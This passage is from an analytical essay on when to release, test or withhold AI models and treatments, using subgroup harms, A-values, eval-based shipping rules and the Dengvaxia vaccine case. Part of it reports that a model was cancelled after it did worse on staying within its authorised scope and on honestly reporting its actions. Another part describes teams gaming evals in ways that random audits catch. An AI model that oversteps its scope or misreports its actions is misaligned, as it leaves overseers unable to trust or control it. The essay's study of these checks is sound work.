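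A first stage chosen by subgroup can do better than a random one. Suppose the developer can afford to run both models during the test but not for ever. As before, giving the new model to subgroup 1 alone has an effect of −16, here until the test ends. If withdrawal is free, the total is

−16 × d − 12.8 × (1 − d) = −12.8 − 3.2d

A slower test now improves the result, since it prolongs a split that is better than any uniform release.

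However, a first stage without subgroup 2 provides no evidence about the flaw from real use, so the developer has to test subgroup 2 separately, with prompts written or collected for the purpose. A developer that widens the release merely because the first users came to no harm may know no more than before about the people it left out.

### Releases that cannot be undone

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw the model, because it does not control the copies that others have made. Cautious users would probably return to the old model if they heard of a flaw, but anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw would keep the new one. The developer can therefore only release permanently or wait, and waiting is better if the test takes less than 22% of the period of use. People may run published weights for years, so this condition is often easy to meet. An 80-day test takes 22%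 of one year but only 7% of three, and waiting would then have an effect of −11.9 instead of −10. Medicine has similar cases, such as the dengue vaccine discussed in the next section, because nobody can take back a dose.

Economists developed the general theory in work on the environment and on investment. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area while the benefits of preserving it are still uncertain, and Claude Henry published a related analysis of irreversible decisions. They showed that a planner who replaces uncertain results with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

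In the example of the possible flaw, a developer that treated the effect in subgroup 2 as a certain +30 would expect −10 from releasing now and −10 × (1 − d) from releasing later, so it would never wait. The correct expected effect of waiting is −12.8 × (1 − d), because the developer can cancel the release if it finds the flaw. The difference of 2.8 × (1 − d) is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

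An irreversible step can still be the right choice for a developer. Quasi-option value is only one consideration, and if the test is slow enough, the benefit of preventing the 10 harmful answers by releasing outweighs it. Waiting also has permanent effects, because no later release can undo the harm that the old model does during the test.

### Adopting a treatment with research or only in research

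Health services face the same choice when a promising treatment has uncertain effects. In 2012 Karl Claxton and colleagues published a framework for decisions by NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. NICE can approve a treatment, reject it, approve it while research continues, or recommend it only for patients who take part in research.

The framework considers whether the research could still go ahead after approval. Once a treatment is available to everyone, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might not get it. Approval could end the research and deprive future patients of its results, even if the treatment looks worthwhile on present evidence. The framework also considers costs, such as new equipment and training, that nobody could recover if the health service later reversed its decision. These costs have the same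 role as K.

For the model release, approval with research means releasing and testing, and use only in research means waiting while a few people have access. If 5% of requests go to the new model during the test, waiting improves by 0.5d. A developer is usually better placed than a health service to choose approval with research, because it can send test prompts to both models after the release without asking anyone to give up the new one. It loses this advantage if it retires the old model, or if the harm appears only in long conversations with real users. It would then have to keep some users on the old model for comparison.

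### The A-value

The calculations above require a probability for each state. Epanomeritakis and Viviano propose a rule for planners who have only an estimate of the average effect and its standard error. Their planner can adopt the new option, keep the old one, or pay for a second study and then decide. They look for the rule with the smallest possible worst-case regret, counting the cost of the second study as part of the regret, and prove that it works like this:

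1. Divide the estimate by its standard error.
2. If the result is further from zero than a certain threshold, decide now according to the sign of the estimate.
3. If not, run the second study, combine the two estimates (giving more weight to the more precise one), and follow the sign of the combined estimate.

The threshold falls as the second study becomes more expensive. It equals 1.96, the value used in a conventional 5% test, if an equally precise second study costs 0.15% of the first study's standard error. If the second study would remove all uncertainty, the threshold equals 1.96 at a cost of 7%. So by this standard, anyone who requires 1.96 before adopting a policy is assuming that repeating the study would cost almost nothing.

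The abstention value, or A-value, is the cost below which the planner should run a second study before deciding. The A-value rises with the p-value, because weaker evidence leaves more to learn. For a given p-value, it also rises in proportion to the standard error, because the possible mistakes are larger.

In the fictitious release, the small test has an estimated average effect of −10 and a standard error of 9.7. The A-value for repeating it is about 0.17 harmful answers per 10,000 requests, or 1,700 over 100 million requests. Planning for the worst case makes little difference here, since a developer that starts with no other information and averages over its uncertainty, as in "What further evidence is worth", would value the same repeat at about 0.22 per 10,000.

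A delay matters much more. Epanomeritakis and Viviano treat the cost of the second study as a fixed sum and leave out the benefits people forgo while waiting. They consider this reasonable when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy. But even a short delay can be too long for an AI model that will soon be replaced. If the repeat takes a week and the model would be in use for a year, waiting forgoes an expected benefit of 10 ÷ 52, or about 0.19, which is more than the whole A-value. The developer should run the second test only if it can release the model in the meantime.

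### Cash transfers and the limits of an average

Epanomeritakis and Viviano calculated A-values for 42 evaluations of programmes that give money to households in low- and middle-income countries. They assumed that each programme would expand to give 10,000 households $1,000 each, and counted one year of increased consumption. The median A-value for an equally precise second study was about $3,500, but the mean was about $310,000. If a second study cost $500,000, it would be worth running for only three of the programmes.

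The largest A-value, $6.8 million, was for a programme in Nepal. Its estimated effect was a fall in monthly consumption of about $4 per $100 transferred, with a standard error of $37, so the evaluation gave almost no information about the programme's effect. The p-value alone is a poor guide to what needs further study. For example, an evaluation in Bangladesh had a standard error ten times as large as one in Kenya and a higher A-value ($198,000 against $30,000), even though its p-value was lower (0.28 against 0.38), which would suggest a more certain result.

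The result for Nepal depends on using no information from other countries. Epanomeritakis and Viviano also tried an empirical Bayes method, which uses all 42 results to estimate the effect of a typical programme and shrinks each estimate towards it. For Nepal, this method gave 99.7% of the weight to the typical programme. A second study as imprecise as the first would then almost never change the decision, so Nepal fell from first place to near the bottom of the list. The earlier disagreement about shrinking subgroup estimates therefore also affects where to collect more data. If cash works in much the same way everywhere, another noisy study in Nepal would waste money.

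An A-value for the average is the same whether the subgroup effects are −20 and +30 or −10 and −10, as long as the standard error of the average is the same. For the cash transfers, Epanomeritakis and Viviano kept only estimates for whole samples and dropped three programmes that reported consumption effects only for particular subgroups. Using only the average is fine if everyone must get the same option. But if a developer can split the release, it also needs to know which subgroup effects it is uncertain about.

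When a research budget cannot cover studies of every policy, they recommend choosing the studies with the highest A-value per unit of cost, with more weight for policies that affect more people. A developer that can choose a model separately for each subgroup could treat the subgroups as two policies. Repeating the small test in subgroup 2 would then be worth about 0.08 harmful answers per 10,000 requests across both subgroups, compared with about 0.01 for repeating it in subgroup 1. The test in subgroup 2 also needs only a quarter as many prompts, so each prompt there is worth roughly 30 times as much.

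### Ship, test or kill

A product team that changes its prompts or models every week can't calculate an A-value from scratch each time. It can run a quick offline evaluation (an "eval") of every change, but it cares about the result for real users. An A/B test, which randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one, would measure that result but takes longer. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks which changes a team can release based on the eval alone.

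The answer depends on whether changes that did well in the eval also did well online. It is not enough for the eval to agree with human judges about individual answers. The rule therefore uses records of earlier changes of the same kind, each with an eval result and an A/B result. Under the simplest version, which assumes that the true gains follow a joint normal distribution,

expected online gain = average online gain + slope × (eval gain − average eval gain)

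A gain here is an improvement, so it has the opposite sign to an effect on risk. The team ships the change if there is at most a small chance, such as 10%, that the online gain is zero or negative. It abandons the change if there is at most a 10% chance that the gain is positive. Otherwise it runs an A/B test.

Schultzberg's running example is a customer support chatbot whose team wants it to resolve more requests without human help. The average past change raised the resolution rate by 0.05 percentage points and the eval score by 0.5 points. Each additional point of eval gain raises the expected resolution gain by about 0.09 percentage points, and the actual resolution gain typically differs from the expected one by about 0.22 percentage points. To be 90% sure that a change is an improvement, the team needs an expected resolution gain of about 0.28 percentage points, which requires an eval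 gain of 2.94 points. It kills changes with an eval gain below −3.02 points. With these thresholds, the team decides 20% of changes without an A/B test, shipping 14% and killing 6%.

Measurement error can make a useful eval look weak. In this example, the eval explains 60% of the true variation in online gains but would appear to explain only 24% in the noisy records. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known sampling error from the variation in the records. This correction doesn't remove bias in the judge. If an AI judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer when it comes from the new version, a true eval gain of 2 points can appear as a loss of 0.25 points. A larger eval makes that wrong figure more precise but doesn't correct it.

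Schultzberg tried the method on headline experiments from the news site Upworthy, which provided 183 usable headline changes. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the online result was the share of readers who clicked. The ratings and clicks were both measured well, but the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The rule would have required an improvement of 134 points on a scale that allows at most 100, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test.

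This shows that the rule can detect when an eval is uninformative and keep the decision from relying on it. The result is weak evidence about AI products in general, since a clear headline may well give readers less reason to click.

### Random audits

Once a team follows the rule, it no longer gets online results for the changes it ships without a test. If developers learn to raise the eval score in ways that don't help users, most of the failures will be among the untested changes, and the remaining A/B tests may look normal.

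Schultzberg simulated this with 150 proposed changes per period. After the link between large eval gains and online gains broke, the team shipped about 19 changes per period. Of these, 31% were useless or harmful, though the rule was meant to limit that share to 10%. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the team also ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it was about to ship, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four periods.

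The changes to audit have to be chosen at random, because a team that picks them itself could pick the ones it already trusts. An audit doesn't have to delay a release, since the team can ship the change to most users and keep a small comparison group on the old version. This is again a release with continued research, and its value depends on whether the team can withdraw the change afterwards.

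Schultzberg warns about subgroups formed by different kinds of change, such as prompt changes and model swaps. Even if an eval doesn't predict the online measure within either group, the pooled records can show a strong relationship when model swaps score higher on both. In one constructed example, the eval explains none of the variation within either group but 81% of it in the pooled data. A team should therefore define the kinds of change in advance and estimate the relationship separately for each.

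The rule does not protect groups of users in this way, because the online result is an average over all users. A release with effects of −20 in subgroup 1 and +30 in subgroup 2 counts as a success, since its average is −10, and the random audits would confirm this. A team could apply the rule to subgroup 2 alone, but it would need far more data, because the subgroup has only a fifth of the users and the sampling variance of each A/B result would be five times as large. In the chatbot example, real differences would then account for about 17% of the variation in recorded online gains, down from 50%, if the true gains vary as much within the subgroup as overall.

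The 10% limit also applies to the probability of a mistake, not its size. The model with a possible flaw has a 20% chance of being worse, so the rule would require a test even if immediate release had the better expected result. The rule could still allow the release of a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. For safety decisions, the team should set the limit according to how much harm a bad release would do, or go back to choosing by expected loss.

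### Whether a developer will keep to its plan

The A-value rule specifies an action for every possible result and assumes the planner will follow it. Lim and Park (2026) show in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that a planner who minimises the largest possible regret may have good reason to abandon the plan once the data arrive.

Their first example uses a rule that Jörg Stoye proved optimal for a trial in which a coin flip decides each person's treatment. The rule compares

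number on the treatment × (success rate − ½)

for the two treatments and chooses the higher. Suppose a new treatment succeeds for 99 of 100 people and the old one for 550 of 1,000. The scores are 49 and 50, so the rule chooses the old treatment, despite a difference in success rates of 44 percentage points with a standard error of about 2. Hardly anyone would go along with this. Lim and Park prove that the rule makes sense after these results only to someone who was certain from the start that the two success rates differed by about 2.3 points.

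Fair coin flips would almost never divide 1,100 people into groups of 100 and 1,000. But Lim and Park find that the rule also conflicts with ordinary tests in less extreme cases, particularly when success rates are close to 0 or 1, as they are in AI safety tests. Suppose a developer assigns 10,000 prompts to two models by coin flip, and the true rates are 52 harmful answers per 10,000 for the old model and 42 for the new one. The old model will give about 26 harmful answers and the new one about 21. The rule subtracts this difference of 5 from half the difference in the number of prompts, a random quantity with a much larger standard deviation of 50. It therefore chooses the new model only about 54% of the time. If the developer sends exactly 5,000 prompts to each model, the rule picks the one with fewer harmful answers, which is the new model about 77% of the time.

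In another of their examples, a planner has results from two pilot studies and knows how much the true gain in each pilot population could differ from the gain in the target population. The first study finds a gain of 5, and the difference is at most 2. The second finds −0.05, and the difference is at most 1. Both estimates have a standard error of 1. The minimax-regret rule rejects the policy because it uses only the second study, whose population is closer to the target. Yet a cautious estimate from the first study, allowing for both sampling error and the difference between populations, is still a gain of 5 − 1.96 − 2 = 1.04 in the target population. A developer with strong results from one country and a weak result from another could face the same problem.

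The A-value rule avoids the worst of this because its final choice always follows the sign of the estimate, but the planner may still change their mind about whether to run the second study. Epanomeritakis and Viviano acknowledge that they rely on commitment and point to settings where it is common, such as drug trials with rules fixed in advance.

Lim and Park instead propose making only plans that the planner will later want to carry out. The planner first decides how it will analyse each possible result, then weights the results by how likely they seem. It needs beliefs about what the study will find, but not about every possible state of the world. One suitable analysis is to choose the action whose largest possible regret within a confidence interval is smallest. After the small test, the 95% interval for the average effect runs from about −29 to +9. The largest possible regret is 9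 if the developer releases the model and 29 if it keeps the old one, so by this rule it should release.

This is attractive to a developer that wants to make a good decision, but less so to a regulator that has to trust the developer. The regulator can't easily tell whether the developer dropped its plan because the plan was absurd or because the developer wanted to release. It would be safer to choose a sensible rule before the test and let an outside body approve any exception.

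### Release delays in 2026

AI companies delayed several steps in 2026, mostly to repair a model or its safeguards rather than to measure an average effect. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face had underlined the growing risks, as had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training, while it strengthened safeguards.

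OpenAI then gathered more evidence about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that by 1 September the company had concluded that the model met the threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person directing every step. OpenAI decided that this called for stronger safeguards. The further tests therefore concerned what the model could do in one category of use, not an average over all requests. That seems right for a danger that comes from attackers, who choose the category themselves.

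Later that month OpenAI called off the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to two evaluations in which the model did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested how it reported its actions. This explanation is more informative than an average because it identifies two areas in which the risk rose. To check the decision, an outsider would also need the size of each effect, the results in other areas and the share of use that each area represents.

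It was also unclear what the company was waiting for. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* described a delay, while Kanchwala described a cancellation. A delay implies that some evidence or repair would allow the release, and outsiders can judge the decision better if they know what that is. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such decisions.

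OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a general sequence of stages. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse for public release. Internal use is a limited release that the company can end fairly easily. But its staff are unlikely to send the same mix of requests as the public, so finding few problems during internal use provides little evidence about subgroups that are rare among software engineers.

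At the end of November, Anthropic put off the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced both delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic was not waiting for a comparison of subgroup effects in either case.

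A delay for repairs can be worth more than a delay for testing. If the developer in the example could use the time to make sure the new model had no flaw, waiting would have an effect of −16 × (1 − d) instead of −12.8 × (1 − d). Waiting would then be better than permanent release if the repair took less than 37.5% of the period of use, compared with 22% for a test. A six-week delay would take up about 12% of a one-year period of use.

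## Whether a gain to one subgroup can offset a harm to another

Across a million requests, the first fictitious release prevents 1,600 harmful answers in subgroup 1 and adds 600 in subgroup 2. A developer that cares only about total expected harm would count this as 1,000 fewer harmful answers. A person who receives one of the 600 added harmful answers could object that the gains went to other people.

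This reply is weak if the subgroups are kinds of request and most people send both. Anyone who sends less than 40% of their requests in subgroup 2 is safer with the new model, including a user whose requests follow the 80/20 mix. But if subgroup 2 is requests in one language or about one illness, some people send nothing else, and they bear the harm while others get the benefit. Health officials faced this problem with Dengvaxia, the first licensed vaccine against dengue.

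### Dengvaxia before November 2017

Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. The virus has four types, and WHO's *Dengue vaccine* (2018) explains that a second infection, with a different type, is more likely to be severe than the first. Third and fourth infections are mostly mild.

Sanofi Pasteur tested its dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, on more than 30,000 children in ten countries in Asia and Latin America. Among those aged 9 to 16, it reduced hospital admissions for dengue by 81% and severe dengue by 93% over the first 25 months. But in the third year, vaccinated children aged 2 to 5 went to hospital with dengue more often than unvaccinated ones. According to an essay in Books and Ideas, the company's researchers attributed this to the children's immature immune systems. Sanofi sought a licence only for people aged 9 and over.

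Another possible explanation was that the vaccine might act like a first infection without symptoms, so that a vaccinated child's first real infection would resemble a dangerous second one. Young children would be more at risk because they are less likely to have already had dengue. The researchers could not easily separate this from the effect of age, because they had taken blood before vaccination from only about 4,000 children. Among the 9- to 16-year-olds in that sample who had not previously had dengue, 1.8% of the vaccinated children and 2.0% of the others later went to hospital with it. This was reassuring, but the sample was too small to settle the question.

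*Deliberations of the SAGE working group* (Wilder-Smith, Hombach and colleagues) describes how WHO's vaccine advisers interpreted this evidence in April 2016. All eight groups that had modelled the vaccine's effects assumed that earlier infection mattered more than age. The advisers therefore knew that the vaccine might harm uninfected children, but they had seen no sign of this in the licensed age group. In July, WHO recommended the vaccine where about 70% or more of the target age group had already had dengue, advised against it below 50%, and asked for more research on uninfected people. *The Dengue Vaccine Dilemma* (Deen, 2016) discussed the conflict between public benefit and individual risk a year before the new data appeared.

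### The reanalysis

Sanofi later found a way to identify which children had been infected with dengue before vaccination. It had blood samples from all participants, but these were taken a month after the third dose, when ordinary tests cannot distinguish antibodies caused by dengue from those caused by the vaccine. Dengvaxia is built on a yellow fever virus and lacks a dengue protein called NS1, so antibodies against NS1 indicate a dengue infection. The new test correctly identified 95% of infected people but only 69% of uninfected people, and the researchers used statistical methods to reduce these errors.

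*Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy* (Sridhar et al., 2018) reports the number of cases over five years per 10,000 children aged 9 to 16.

| | Unvaccinated | Vaccinated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected before, hospital admission | 188 | 38 | −150 |
| Infected before, severe dengue | 48 | 8 | −40 |
| Never infected, hospital admission | 109 | 157 | +48 |
| Never infected, severe dengue | 17 | 40 | +23 |

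The evidence of harm in this age group is weaker than the table suggests. Sridhar and colleagues report hazard ratios, which compare the rate of an outcome in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, with 1 meaning no difference. For hospital admission among the uninfected, the ratio was 1.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 2.68. A rough Gail–Simon test for opposite signs, using the hazard ratios for infected and uninfected children, gives a statistic of about 1.1, below the critical value of 2.71. For all children aged 2 to 16, the ratio among the uninfected was 1.75, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.70, and the statistic is about 6.5. The trials are therefore good evidence of opposite signs for children as a whole. For older children, the case for opposite signs also depends on biological evidence. Severe dengue in vaccinated children who had never been infected resembled severe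 dengue in unvaccinated children who had been infected before, as expected if the vaccine acts like a first infection.

If we take the effects on severe dengue at face value, the vaccine reduces total severe cases when more than 23 ÷ (23 + 40), or about 37%, of children have already been infected. Wilder-Smith and colleagues give the totals for a million vaccinated children where that share is 80%. The other rows apply the same effects to other shares.

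| Infected before | Severe cases prevented | Severe cases caused | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,200 | 1,610 | +410 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,150 | −850 |
| 70% | 2,800 | 690 | −2,110 |
| 80% | 3,200 | 460 | −2,740 |

The first two rows are only a guide, because the virus is usually less common where fewer children have had dengue, and both effects would probably be smaller there.

The new data gave WHO evidence of harm to a group that a blood test could identify. The average effect still had the same sign in the places where WHO had recommended the vaccine, so a planner who cared only about the total could have kept the 2016 policy.

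### The Philippine programme

The Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren against dengue in April 2016 in regions where the disease was common. WHO's *Safety of dengue vaccine in the Philippines* (2018) reports that more than 875,000 children received at least one dose and almost 350,000 received all three. Some doctors had warned against the programme. According to Scientific American's *How the World's First Dengue Vaccination Drive Ended in Disaster*, Janette Garin, then health secretary, replied that medical practitioners who spread misinformation about the vaccine would be responsible for every dengue death it could have prevented.

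In November 2017 Sanofi advised against vaccinating people who had never had dengue, and the government stopped the programme the next month. If 80% of the 875,000 children had been infected before and the trial results applied to all the children, the vaccine would prevent about 2,800 severe cases over five years and cause about 400. The real numbers could be quite different because most of the children did not complete the course.

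Nobody can say which children the vaccine harmed. WHO's safety committee considered reports on 14 children who had died, three of whom had dengue shock syndrome. A vaccinated child can get severe dengue because the vaccine failed to protect them or because it made the infection worse, and doctors cannot tell which happened in a single case. The committee concluded that such cases should be classified as indeterminate. By September 2018, 154 vaccinated children had died of various illnesses, and Scientific American reports that the vast majority of these deaths had nothing to do with the vaccine. The prevented cases are even harder to identify, since no family knows that its child would otherwise have fallen ill.

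*Ethics of a partially effective dengue vaccine* (Halstead, Katzelnick and colleagues, 2020) presents the Philippine case as a lesson in the ethics of a vaccine that protects some children and makes others more vulnerable. A fair judgement of the officials has to separate their decision to start the programme from what the reanalysis found later. The government bought the vaccine in 2015, before WHO had recommended it for anyone. WHO's advisers did not support its use in areas with a lot of dengue until April 2016, the month the programme began. The officials also had reason to know that the safety data on uninfected children were limited. A Philippine court acquitted Garin and several other health officials of graft and technical malversation over the 3.55-billion-peso purchase contract (Laqui, 2026, *Sandiganbayan acquits Garin in Dengvaxia vaccine case*), but the verdict does not settle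 whether the programme was ethical.

### Testing before vaccination

In 2018, WHO's advisers weighed whether to vaccinate everyone in areas where more than 80% of children had been infected, or to test each child and vaccinate only those with a past infection. They clearly preferred testing, which, like a split release, keeps the benefit for one group and spares the other most of the harm. WHO adopted this recommendation in September but still allowed countries to consider mass vaccination where at least 80% of nine-year-olds had been infected.

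Testing children before vaccination did not clearly reduce total harm. Suppose 80% of a million children have been infected and the test correctly identifies 98% of the uninfected. Vaccinating only those who test positive would cause about 9 severe cases, compared with 460 under mass vaccination. But missing 20% of the infected children would leave 640 severe cases that mass vaccination would have prevented, so the total would be about 190 higher than with mass vaccination. The test would have to detect at least 86% of the infected children to produce a lower total.

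The advisers also had practical reasons for preferring testing to mass vaccination. Few areas had infection rates above 80%, and finding them would have required many local surveys. Testing made it possible to protect previously infected children in other areas, and the advisers feared that mass vaccination would damage trust in other vaccines. But no rapid test was licensed for this purpose in 2018, and waiting for one meant leaving previously infected children unprotected. Laydon, Dorigatti and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy profile of the CYD-TDV dengue vaccine revealed by Bayesian survival analysis*, later found that protection is long-lived in people infected before, so it matters more both to find them and to avoid delaying their vaccination.

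WHO also now advises researchers testing a new dengue vaccine to take blood from every participant before the first dose and to report results separately for people with and without an earlier dengue infection. Doing this in the original trials would have added only a small fraction to their cost, and officials would probably have known about the harm before any public programme began.

### Counting every case equally

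The best argument for minimising total harm is that a severe case of dengue is equally bad whoever has it. If a government refuses to vaccinate a million children, 80% of whom have been infected, it spares 460 children severe dengue but leaves 3,200 others to get it. The same blood test can also identify those 3,200.

Many people nevertheless think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one. *Trolleyology and the Dengue Vaccine Dilemma* (Rosenbaum, 2018) compares the choice to the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Wilder-Smith and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how many cases a vaccine must prevent for each case it causes. Any number above one is enough for someone who counts only the total, but someone who required ten would reject mass vaccination even at an infection rate of 80%, where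 the vaccine prevents about seven cases of severe dengue for each one it causes.

A developer can also defend the total by arguing that a user who loses from one release may gain from the next. If the losses fall on different people each time, minimising total harm could leave nearly everyone safer in the long run. This argument fails if the same group loses repeatedly, and speakers of languages with little training data might reasonably suspect that they are such a group.

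Under partial aggregation, which Francis examines, many somewhat smaller harms can outweigh a serious harm, but no number of trivial ones can. This view does not clearly rule out mass vaccination, since the cases prevented and caused are equally serious. It would matter more for a chatbot update that improved advice on minor ailments but worsened advice to people in a suicidal crisis. Giving serious harms a very large weight leads to a similar answer, except that enough minor gains can always outweigh the serious harm.

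### Protecting every identifiable group

A stricter rule forbids making any identifiable group worse off. Its defenders can point out that a gain to one person does not compensate another, and can cite the doctor's duty to do no harm.

This rule permits some risky vaccines. Rotavirus vaccine occasionally causes a dangerous bowel obstruction, but doctors cannot predict in which children, and for each child the expected benefit is far greater than the risk. With Dengvaxia, a test could identify the children for whom the expected risk outweighed the benefit. Wilder-Smith and colleagues suggest that the duty to do no harm might therefore require officials to identify those children and not vaccinate them.

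Whether a harm is acceptable also depends on the alternatives. KQED's *The Vaccine Dilemma* describes how the oral polio vaccine's small risk of causing paralysis became intolerable once a safer but more expensive injection was available. Similarly, a developer that can keep the old model for subgroup 2 at little cost can hardly justify exposing those users to the new one.

The rule is much less convincing when the developer must use one model for both subgroups. If the developer may not release the new model because it harms subgroup 2, the old model stays in use and subgroup 1 gets 20 avoidable harmful answers per 10,000 requests. If the new model were already in use, the same rule would forbid going back, because that would harm subgroup 1. The outcome therefore depends on which model came first. The rule also blocks more releases as the developer divides the requests into more subgroups.

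Whether a group is worse off at all can also depend on the time period considered. In places where almost everyone eventually catches dengue twice, an unvaccinated child will face the dangerous second infection later. The modellers' assumptions imply that vaccinating an uninfected child there brings the danger forward, raising the risk over five years but leaving the lifetime risk about the same. Wilder-Smith and colleagues caution that the trials cannot confirm this, and that bringing forward a potentially fatal disease is an ethical problem in itself.

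### Priority for the worst-off

Another view gives more weight to gains and losses for people who are already badly off. In the fictitious release, subgroup 2 has the higher risk under the old model, at 60 compared with 50, and the new model raises it to 90, so the extra weight counts against the release. As with harms of different severity, the developer should keep the old model if the weight for subgroup 2 is above about 2.67.

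The same view favours vaccination with Dengvaxia. Without the vaccine, the risk of severe dengue is 48 per 10,000 for children who have already been infected and 17 per 10,000 for those who have not. Mass vaccination helps the previously infected children and lowers the higher of the two groups' risks from 48 to 40 per 10,000. A planner who gave absolute priority to the group at greatest risk would therefore choose mass vaccination over no vaccination, despite the harm to the uninfected.

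The answer can change again if "worst-off" refers to how people's lives turn out instead of the risks they face. The worst-off children are then those who get severe dengue, whichever group they came from. If their cases are equally bad, giving them priority means minimising the total number of severe cases. However, being poor or lacking a hospital nearby seems to matter more than the risk of one disease, so a developer cannot give priority to the worst-off by looking at failure rates alone.

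### Accepting a risk beforehand

The remaining position is that a risk is acceptable if each person would have reason to accept it in advance. Suppose a child lives where 80% of children have been infected, and nobody knows whether this child is one of them. Without the vaccine, the child's five-year risk of severe dengue is 0.8 × 48 + 0.2 × 17, or about 42 per 10,000. With it, the risk is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 40, or about 14 per 10,000. Parents there therefore all have a reason to accept the vaccine, although some children will be worse off.

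Under what economists call the ex ante Pareto principle, a planner should choose one option over another if it gives everyone better prospects. The philosopher Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, uses a related idea to defend contractualism, the theory that an action is right if one can justify it to each person affected. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains that contractualism does not let a planner add up benefits and harms across different people. It could therefore seem to forbid any vaccine that would seriously harm somebody. Frick answers that for many risks, the planner should justify the policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows the results.

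Frick's examples resemble the dengue case. A virus will kill a million children if nobody acts. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a permanent limp. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick thinks it may be better than the first, because it could be in every child's interest. A third has the same expected number of deaths, 1,000. It saves 999,000 children completely but is certain to fail for 1,000 whose genes doctors have already identified. Frick's view rules out the third vaccine, because those 1,000 children would have good reason to prefer the limp.

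A child offered Dengvaxia may not know their subgroup until they take a blood test. A child who tests negative (assuming the test is accurate) faces an increase in risk from 17 to 40 and should refuse the vaccine. Knowing one's subgroup matters in the same way for chatbot users. If subgroup 2 consists of speakers of a particular language, they know they belong to it and could not accept the release on the ground that it might help them. If subgroup 2 consists of people with an undiagnosed illness, and each user has a 20% chance of being one of them, everyone can accept the release on the basis of its average effect of −10.

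If a policy is justified because everyone would accept it given what they know, decision-makers have a reason to keep people uninformed. A government could keep mass vaccination acceptable to everyone by not offering the test for past dengue infection, and a developer could do the same by not reporting results by language. The natural fix is to ask what people would accept after any reasonable inquiry. For Dengvaxia in 2018, the answer would depend on how soon a good rapid test could be ready. A developer that has already measured the effect in each language cannot use missing information as an excuse.

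Accepting a risk beforehand can conflict with the sure-thing principle, even when the ignorance is genuine. Suppose a minister would refuse to vaccinate everyone after seeing a list of the uninfected children, whichever children were on it. The vaccine does not affect who is on the list, so the principle implies that the minister should also refuse without seeing it. But without the list, vaccination is in every child's interest. A minister who cares only about the total avoids this conflict, because 3,200 cases outnumber 460 with or without the list.

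### How to describe the people affected

Anna Mahtani, in *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017), raises a deeper problem by arguing that a person's prospects can depend on how one refers to them. Suppose the planner knows that exactly one of five children, Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eva, has never had dengue, but not which one. When the children are referred to by name, each has a 20% chance of being the uninfected one, and vaccination improves the prospects of all five. But the planner can also refer to one of them as "the child who has never had dengue", and that child's prospects are worse with the vaccine. The ex ante Pareto principle therefore recommends vaccination when the children are named but not when one is described this way, even though the children and the facts are the same.

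Mahtani's later paper, *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, finds that almost every policy choice allows many such rival descriptions. Mahtani considers two ways to complete the principle and prefers the one on which an option counts as better for everyone only if it is better for everyone under every acceptable set of descriptions. The principle would then no longer support mass vaccination of the five children.

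This principle may be too demanding. In a fair lottery for a scarce medicine, someone described as "the person who will lose" has worse prospects than someone described as a ticket holder, and every lottery has a loser. If the planner had to respect that description, no lottery would count as giving everyone a fair chance. One could limit the principle to names, but names have no obvious moral importance. A more practical limit would be to count only descriptions that someone could use to treat people differently. Once a blood test exists, a planner could use "the child who has never had dengue" in this way, but no one could use "the person who will lose" until after the draw.

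Contractualists also disagree about harms to people whom nobody can yet identify. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska gives priority to standpoints that certainly belong to real people over those that may belong to nobody. Among a million children in the Philippines, some have certainly never had dengue, even if nobody knows which. But a model with a 20% chance of a flaw may harm no one. On this view, the release with a known effect of +30 in subgroup 2 could be harder to justify than the one with a 20% chance of +150, although the expected harm is the same.

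Francis rejects the common ex ante view because it gives too much priority to identified victims over statistical ones, and argues that preventing a small risk to many people is sometimes better than saving a few from certain harm. That criticism seems strong when a developer must choose between the two groups. It is a much weaker objection to an inexpensive test or a split release that protects the identified group while keeping the gain to the others.

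### A railway rule that allows offsetting

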